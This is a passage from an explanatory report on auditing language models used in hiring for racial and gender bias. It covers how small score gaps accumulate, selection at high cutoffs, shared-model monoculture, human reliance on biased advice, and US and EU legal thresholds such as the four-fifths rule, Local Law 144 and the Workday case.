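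The total effect on many people is the gap multiplied by the number of people, assuming only that the gap stays the same outside the audit. The effect on one person is harder to predict. Suppose one job-seeker has a 10% chance of an offer from each application and another has a 9% chance, and the results are independent. After ten applications, their chances of at least one offer differ by four percentage points. After fifty, they differ by only 0.4 points, because both almost certainly have an offer by then. The second job-seeker still needs about 11% more applications on average to get an offer. The effect of the bias therefore grows and then shrinks when measured by the chance of having a job, but stays constant when measured by the effort needed to find one.

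Primbs and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, object that the argument "small effects add up" could justify calling any effect important. They want evidence for the claim, or at least falsifiable reasoning. Anvari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, add that processes that amplify an effect often operate alongside others that counteract it. For instance, people may get used to a repeated influence or compensate for it. A rejected applicant might apply elsewhere, or become discouraged and stop applying, which would amplify the original effect.

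### Promotion through eight levels

The best-known demonstration of how small biases accumulate is the computer simulation in *Male-Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996). It modelled a company with eight levels and equal numbers of men and women applying at the bottom. In each cycle some employees left, and the company promoted the highest-rated people to replace them. When a bias in favour of men explained 1% of the variance in ratings, women ended up with only 35% of the top-level posts. When it explained 5%, they ended up with 29%.

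A bias that explains 1% of the variance is larger than it sounds, because with equal numbers of men and women it equals a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran found a gap of 0.04 standard deviations in hiring ratings between Black and White names, which explains about 0.04% of the variance. The simulation therefore doesn't show the effect of biases as small as those in many current audits.

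The simulation's result also depends on how the imaginary company works. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the simulation and found that the men's advantage took decades of ordinary promotion cycles to develop. It also required the same bias in every cycle and a low, constant rate of departures unrelated to performance. The advantage shrank when departures depended more on performance. In an earlier follow-up, *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) found that even with a 5% bias, women held a larger share of senior posts than the 17% the model was meant to reproduce. When they added a division between line and staff jobs, women's share of chief executive posts at large companies fell to 5% with the bias, compared with 25% to 30% with the division alone.

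In *Insidious Nonetheless*, Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021) replaced the general bias with six specific ones, such as giving women less credit for successful projects. Men received only about 3% more credit on average. Small biases that occurred often did the most to reduce the number of women at the top. Unequal access to career-making projects greatly affected the individuals concerned, but occurred too rarely to change every level of the company. The women who reached the top had more successes than the men there, because they had needed more to get the same ratings.

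That last result suggests how a later stage could offset bias from an earlier one. If a biased model screens applicants and an unbiased interviewer then assesses those who pass, the disfavoured candidates who pass should be slightly stronger on average and do slightly better in the interview. If the interviewer relies on the model's score instead, the bias counts twice. An audit of the model alone can't distinguish these situations.

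### Selection at a high cutoff

A small shift in scores has a larger proportional effect when fewer people succeed. Suppose an employer selects everyone above a single pass mark from two groups of equal size. Both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, but one group's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower. The table also shows a gap of 0.04 standard deviations, the size of the gap in the hiring ratings above.

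| Share of all applicants selected | Lower group's selection rate relative to the other's, gap of 0.1 | The same, gap of 0.04 | Fewer selected per 10,000 in the lower group, gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 97% | 399 |
| 10% | 84% | 93% | 175 |
| 1% | 77% | 90% | 27 |
| 0.1% | 71% | 87% | 3 |

The same shift removes a larger share of the people above a high pass mark than above a low one, because the bell curve falls more steeply relative to its height towards the upper end. But far fewer people score near a high mark, so the number who lose a place falls from 399 to 3 per 10,000 as the pass mark rises. The table therefore supports concern about who gets the rarest positions more than it supports a claim of widespread harm. *Bias in Context* (Hardy et al., 2022) also used simulations to argue that small biases in hiring evaluations have large consequences.

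This calculation is valid only if the standard deviation measures the spread between applicants. In the earlier invented example, the gap was 0.04 standard deviations when measured that way, but 0.5 when measured against the spread between repeated runs. If only the top 1% of applicants are selected, using 0.5 would suggest that the lower-scoring group is selected at about 26% of the other group's rate, when the correct figure is about 90%.

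The calculation also assumes that the shift is the same for strong and weak applicants. A model could score the best résumés the same way for both groups and penalise one group only on borderline résumés, in which case a high pass mark would remove the gap instead of enlarging it. Many models give whole-number ratings, so hundreds of applicants may tie at the top, and the result then depends on how the employer breaks ties. An auditor who has the individual scores should apply the employer's real pass mark and count how many applicants in each group pass, which doesn't require assuming a bell curve.

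Differences in spread can matter as much as differences in the average. If two groups have the same average but one group's scores vary 5% more, the groups pass equally often when half of all candidates are selected. When only the top 1% are selected, the less varied group's selection rate is about 74% of the other's. Meldgin and colleagues likewise found in simulations that differences in spread often had larger cumulative effects than differences in the average. An audit that reports only average ratings would miss differences in spread.

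### One model, many employers

Human employers have different biases, so some of the biases cancel out across applications. The gender gaps that Kline and colleagues measured averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between companies. Someone who applied to 25 such companies chosen at random would typically face an average gap of about half a point in either direction. If all 25 used one model with a gap of 2.7 points, the applicant would face that gap at every company.

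Shared models also make individual mistakes harder to escape. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the decisions are independent, about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same model with the same prompt and pass mark, and the model always gives a résumé the same score, half are rejected by all ten. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. It can harm people of any group, and an audit that compares group averages would not detect it.

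Real cases lie between these extremes, because employers write different prompts, advertise different jobs and choose different models. Changing models gives less protection when the models are biased in the same direction, as thirteen of the fourteen were in the audit by Gao and colleagues. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct a bias for every employer at once.

### People who follow biased advice

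Many employers have a person review the model's recommendation, which would limit the damage if reviewers noticed and corrected the bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each task presented a job and five male candidates, four with résumés of similar quality and one who was clearly unqualified. Of the four qualified candidates, two were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group.

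The researchers made up the AI recommendations so they could control the bias. They matched the "moderate" bias towards White candidates to the average preference of three résumé-matching models, and made the moderate bias in the other direction equally large. The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and how often participants did.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: people |
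|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants followed the advice closely whichever group it favoured, but resisted it slightly when it was most extreme. Even those who called the recommendations poor were much less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the advice recommended only candidates from the other group. Participants' IAT scores did not help predict their choices.

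The experiment is strong evidence that a human reviewer may not remove a large bias. It is weaker evidence about small biases, because even the mildest biased advice favoured one group about three times as often as the other. If people copied a two-point bias as closely, their decisions would have a gap of about two points, but confirming that would take nearly 10,000 decisions under each kind of advice, and the analysis had only 1,526 in total. Wilson and colleagues describe people as almost exactly replicating moderate bias because the two rates did not differ significantly. This does not show that the rates were equal, and for low-status jobs they were about six points apart.

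The task also encouraged people to follow the advice. The qualified candidates were nearly interchangeable, time was short, and a poor choice had no consequences. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired might take more care, but might also have less time. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and Wilson and colleagues recommend further studies with professional recruiters.

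### Developers' reports of very low rates

OpenAI has published two estimates that make bias in ChatGPT look rare. Both count biased responses, whereas the audits described so far measure average differences between groups.

*Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) examined whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers. The researchers generated responses to real requests under names associated with different genders and races, then had GPT-4o look for harmful stereotypes in the differences. OpenAI reported harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and up to about 1% in some areas for an older model. It found no difference in overall response quality between groups.

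This study measures effects on the user, so the result doesn't show how ChatGPT assesses other people, such as job applicants. The rate also leaves out differences that GPT-4o, the judge, did not rate as harmful stereotypes. Its ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial and ethnic ones, so the figures for race are less reliable.

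In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, and most requests have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean a rate of 1% among political responses. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. In a separate test with about 500 prompts, OpenAI found that its models stayed close to neutral on neutral questions but showed moderate bias when the wording was emotionally charged.

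An OpenAI language model also judged the political responses, using the company's own definition of bias. A judge that flags only one response in 10,000 can't be raising many false alarms, but it could be missing many real cases. To estimate how many, people would have to read a sample of the responses it passed, drawn mainly from political conversations because a random sample would contain almost none.

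Even a low rate of bias can produce many biased responses when volume is high. In a billion responses, a rate of 0.01% means 100,000 biased responses, and 0.1% means a million. These totals don't measure how much harm each response caused, and a slanted sentence in one conversation is usually less serious than a lost job. The rate is useful for comparing versions of a model, as long as the judge and the mix of requests stay the same.

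A count of visibly biased responses can also be zero even when responses differ greatly between groups. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo answered only yes or no. Neither answer contains a stereotype, so a judge reading the responses one at a time would find nothing wrong. The 2.12-point gap appears only when someone compares the answers for the two groups of names.

### Setting a smallest effect of interest

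Costs and volumes give one way to set the margin for an equivalence test. If a correction would remove the gap completely, it is worth making when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. The smallest gap that justifies it is

δ = K / (N × H)

where K is the yearly cost of the correction, N is the number of applicants in the disfavoured group each year, and H is the harm from one lost approval, in the same currency as K. All the figures below are invented.

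| | One employer | A large screening provider |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of correction (K) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Applicants in the group (N) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm per lost approval (H) | $500 | $500 |
| Smallest gap worth correcting (δ) | 0.4 points | 0.02 points |

The provider should care about a gap one twentieth the size, because it can spread the cost of a correction over a hundred times as many people. This makes the argument from volume specific enough for critics to check, as Primbs and colleagues ask. Under this version of the argument, high volume doesn't make every gap important, because a gap must be larger to matter when the correction costs more per applicant.

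H is the most difficult quantity to set. Losing a phone screen lowers an applicant's chance of getting a job by an amount that depends on how many of those screened eventually receive offers. When the number of places is fixed, every place that one group loses goes to the other, so H has to represent the harm of an unfair allocation, not a loss of jobs overall. People who think unequal treatment is wrong whatever its size would reject the calculation or make H very large. Auditors should therefore publish their value of H and show how the margin changes with it.

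Some researchers use rough severity weights instead of money. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) gives bias a weight of three in areas such as medicine and hiring, two in education and translation, and one in summaries and general chat, though it acknowledges that these categories involve subjective judgement. It reports that the weights substantially changed the ranking of eight models, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place. But its "unweighted" scores match each model's result on a single benchmark, BBQ, not the average of all twelve datasets. With equal weights for all twelve, GPT-4.1 would score 48.6 instead of 47.5 and would still be fifth. The weights mattered little for these models, and they don't show how small a bias has to be before it is negligible.

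A human baseline shows whether a model would be better than the process it replaces. If an employer's recruiters have a gap of 2.1 points, switching to a model with a gap of 0.5 points would reduce lost approvals by about three quarters. But 2.1 points is not a suitable margin, because a model just below it would preserve nearly all of the existing discrimination. Gaps also vary widely between companies, so an employer should measure its own recruiters on the same applications as the model where possible. If those recruiters will review the model's decisions, the fair comparison is between recruiters working alone and recruiters working with the model.

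The resulting margin may be too small to test. If 6% of pairs are discordant and the true gap is zero, showing that the gap is below 0.4 percentage points takes about 32,000 counterfactual pairs, which is feasible, but showing that it is below 0.02 points takes nearly 13 million. The provider in the example would do better to spend the money on removing names from applications than on trying to prove that names have no effect, although the remaining text might still reveal an applicant's group.

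## What thresholds do law and regulation use?

American judges and regulators mostly use two rules of thumb from the 1970s to decide whether a difference between groups is large enough to need an explanation. One compares selection rates as a ratio, and the other counts the standard deviations between the actual result and the expected one. The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

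Both rules help to apply Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of claim under it. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of their group. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another, without sufficient business justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test, though neither was significantly related to the jobs in question.

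### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which use the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, and generally don't treat a higher ratio that way.

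Under the same passage, a smaller difference may still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

The rule allows a gap of up to one fifth of the highest selection rate, so the permitted gap in percentage points shrinks as that rate falls. If the most selected group is chosen 92% of the time, another group can trail by 18 percentage points. At a rate of 10% the limit is two points, and at 1% it is 0.2 points. All fourteen models in the audit by Gao and colleagues would easily meet the rule on race, since the lowest ratio, for Llama-3.1-8B, is about 0.93.

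### Two or three standard deviations

The second test comes from Castaneda v. Partida (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about how a Texas county chose people for grand jury service. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over eleven years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or 12. The shortfall of 349 people was about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court observed that with samples this large, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

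Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.05 and three to about 0.003, so this is an ordinary significance test, which doesn't measure the size of a disparity. If the county had summoned 22,362 people with the same shortfall of 349, the gap would have been 1.6 percentage points instead of 40, but it would still have passed the test at 5.7 standard deviations.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to employment later that year, in Hazelwood School District v. United States. Of 405 teachers the district had recently hired, 15 were Black. Whether that was suspicious depended on the labour market used for comparison. If the area included the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of its teachers were Black, which puts the shortfall at 6.5 standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%, which puts the shortfall at 1.7 standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a decision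 on which area was the right comparison.

### How the two tests conflict

The table applies both tests to four results. The first and third are invented.

| Result | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large audit, 24,000 applications per group | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers | 9.65% and 6.45% | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| One employer, 200 applicants per group | 9.5% and 6.5% | 0.68 | 1.1 |
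| GPT-3.5-turbo, paired test | 92.06% and 89.94% | 0.98 | 13.7 |

The large audit passes the four-fifths rule but fails the significance test, and the small employer does the opposite. Only Bertrand and Mullainathan's result fails both. Eight of the fourteen models have racial gaps of more than three standard deviations, yet all fourteen pass the four-fifths rule.

Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff has to show that a difference is *practically* significant, meaning large enough to be important. In Waisome v. Port Authority (1991), 455 of 508 White candidates passed a written police examination, compared with 50 of 64 Black candidates. The impact ratio was 0.87 and the difference was 2.68 standard deviations. The federal appeals court in New York found this insufficient, partly because two more passes by Black candidates would have brought the difference below two standard deviations.

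In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), the appeals court in Boston held that a plaintiff with statistically significant evidence did not also have to prove practical significance to establish a disparate impact. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets had tested positive for drugs in a hair test, compared with 0.3% of White ones, so the impact ratio, calculated from pass rates, was 0.99. The ruling did not make the test unlawful, because the police department could still defend it as job-related.

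The reasoning in Jones would help a plaintiff with a one-point gap from a large sample. The reasoning in Waisome is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because it partly concerned evidence that would have lost statistical significance if a couple of decisions had gone differently. GPT-3.5-turbo would have had to approve about 450 more of the candidates with Black names to bring its 2.12-point racial gap below two standard deviations. A court could still reject that gap as too small.

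### Identical applications and real applicants

Judges and regulators developed these tests for real groups of applicants, who differ in experience, education and other ways. A counterfactual audit holds those things equal. An auditor can put its approval rates into the same formula, but the resulting ratio measures the effect of a name and doesn't predict the ratio an employer will see.

Suppose a screening system ignores names but marks applicants down for employment gaps, which are more common among the women who apply. A name-swap audit would show no difference, but in the real pool 45% of men and 30% of women pass, an impact ratio of 0.67. The employer would then have to explain why employment gaps matter for the job.

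Suppose another system approves the same résumé four percentage points less often under a woman's name than under a man's. The women in this pool are better qualified than the men and would have passed 44% of the time without the penalty. With the penalty, both groups pass 40% of the time, so the impact ratio is 1.00 even though the system treats women worse.

The four-fifths rule is no defence for the second system. Title VII protects "any individual" from discrimination because of sex and sets no tolerated amount. A name-swap audit is strong evidence that the name changed the decisions, but it doesn't settle the legal questions of whether a particular applicant lost a job because of the name, or whether an employer that didn't know about the system's preference intended to discriminate. An employer needs both kinds of test, and should run the second on its own applicants.

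### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required an independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit reports the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

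The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the published figure might help someone suing under another law. The law also does not require confidence intervals, significance tests or name swaps.

Comparing scores at the median can also understate the disparity if the employer interviews only the top 1%, because a small gap in scores has a larger proportional effect on pass rates when the pass mark is high. As Facchini notes, the result serves as regulatory evidence for up to a year, but a provider can change the model during that time.

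Few employers appear to publish these audits. For Null Compliance (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers without a posted report may still be complying with the law. They may use no such tool, or may have decided that their tool doesn't substantially assist or replace human judgement, a decision outsiders usually can't check.

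The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The city agency responsible had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had also relied mainly on complaints, and candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about.

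### US federal policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted *Title VII and AI* (2023), its guidance on how employers could assess adverse impact from AI hiring tools.

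The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, set out the legal argument for this policy in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion dated 9 June 2026. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make race-based decisions to avoid liability. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better.

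Under the statute, as Congress amended it in 1991, a disparate-impact claim has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". The plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel would make the first and third steps hard for plaintiffs and the second easy for employers, who would need only a rational business purpose. It treats statistics as one possible sign of intentional discrimination and gives no ratio or number of standard deviations that would be enough.

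A name-swap audit would suit this approach better than an impact ratio does, because it isolates the tool as the cause of any disparity. It also suggests a simple alternative, deleting the names, although this hardly changed the disparities in the Texas applications that Gaebler and colleagues redacted.

The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts can reject it. Griggs poses a difficulty for the opinion because the Supreme Court allowed a disparate-impact claim in that case even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. It also maintains that the law protects majority groups equally, which matters for audits because most recent models lean towards Black and female candidates.

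Agencies soon acted on the opinion. The federal personnel agency, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines with a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had reached the White House for review by October.

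Rescission would remove the EEOC's four-fifths rule but leave the underlying statute in place. According to the National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and courts may continue to find the old guidelines persuasive. Employers would lose an accepted method of proving that a selection procedure is job-related. In practice, rescission would therefore change who enforces the law and how predictable lawsuits are.

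### The Workday case

The main private test case is Mobley v. Workday, filed in California in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, rejected applicants because of race, age and disability. In May 2025 the judge allowed him to represent applicants aged 40 or over who choose to join the age claim, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

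Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The Justice Department's opinion does not affect this part of the case because it expressly excludes age claims.

In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday must face class claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao and colleagues report. The decision was on a motion to dismiss, according to the law firm Duane Morris, so it did not settle whether the software discriminates or how large a disparity the plaintiffs must show. According to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a plaintiff must first identify a specific neutral practice with a "statistically significant impact on a protected class". With enough applications, a very small difference could meet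 that standard, which would make the disagreement over practical significance important.

### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required users to assess their systems' impact every year. It did not specify what impact ratio or significance level would count as discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review instead of the general duty of care, and it also sets no statistical threshold.

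The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Before selling one, a provider must check it against the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment, which the provider can carry out itself. The provider must also monitor the system afterwards. It must examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

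The Act sets no maximum gap, minimum sample or required significance level for bias. A provider therefore has to choose and justify its own margin, and two providers could reach different conclusions about the same two-point gap.
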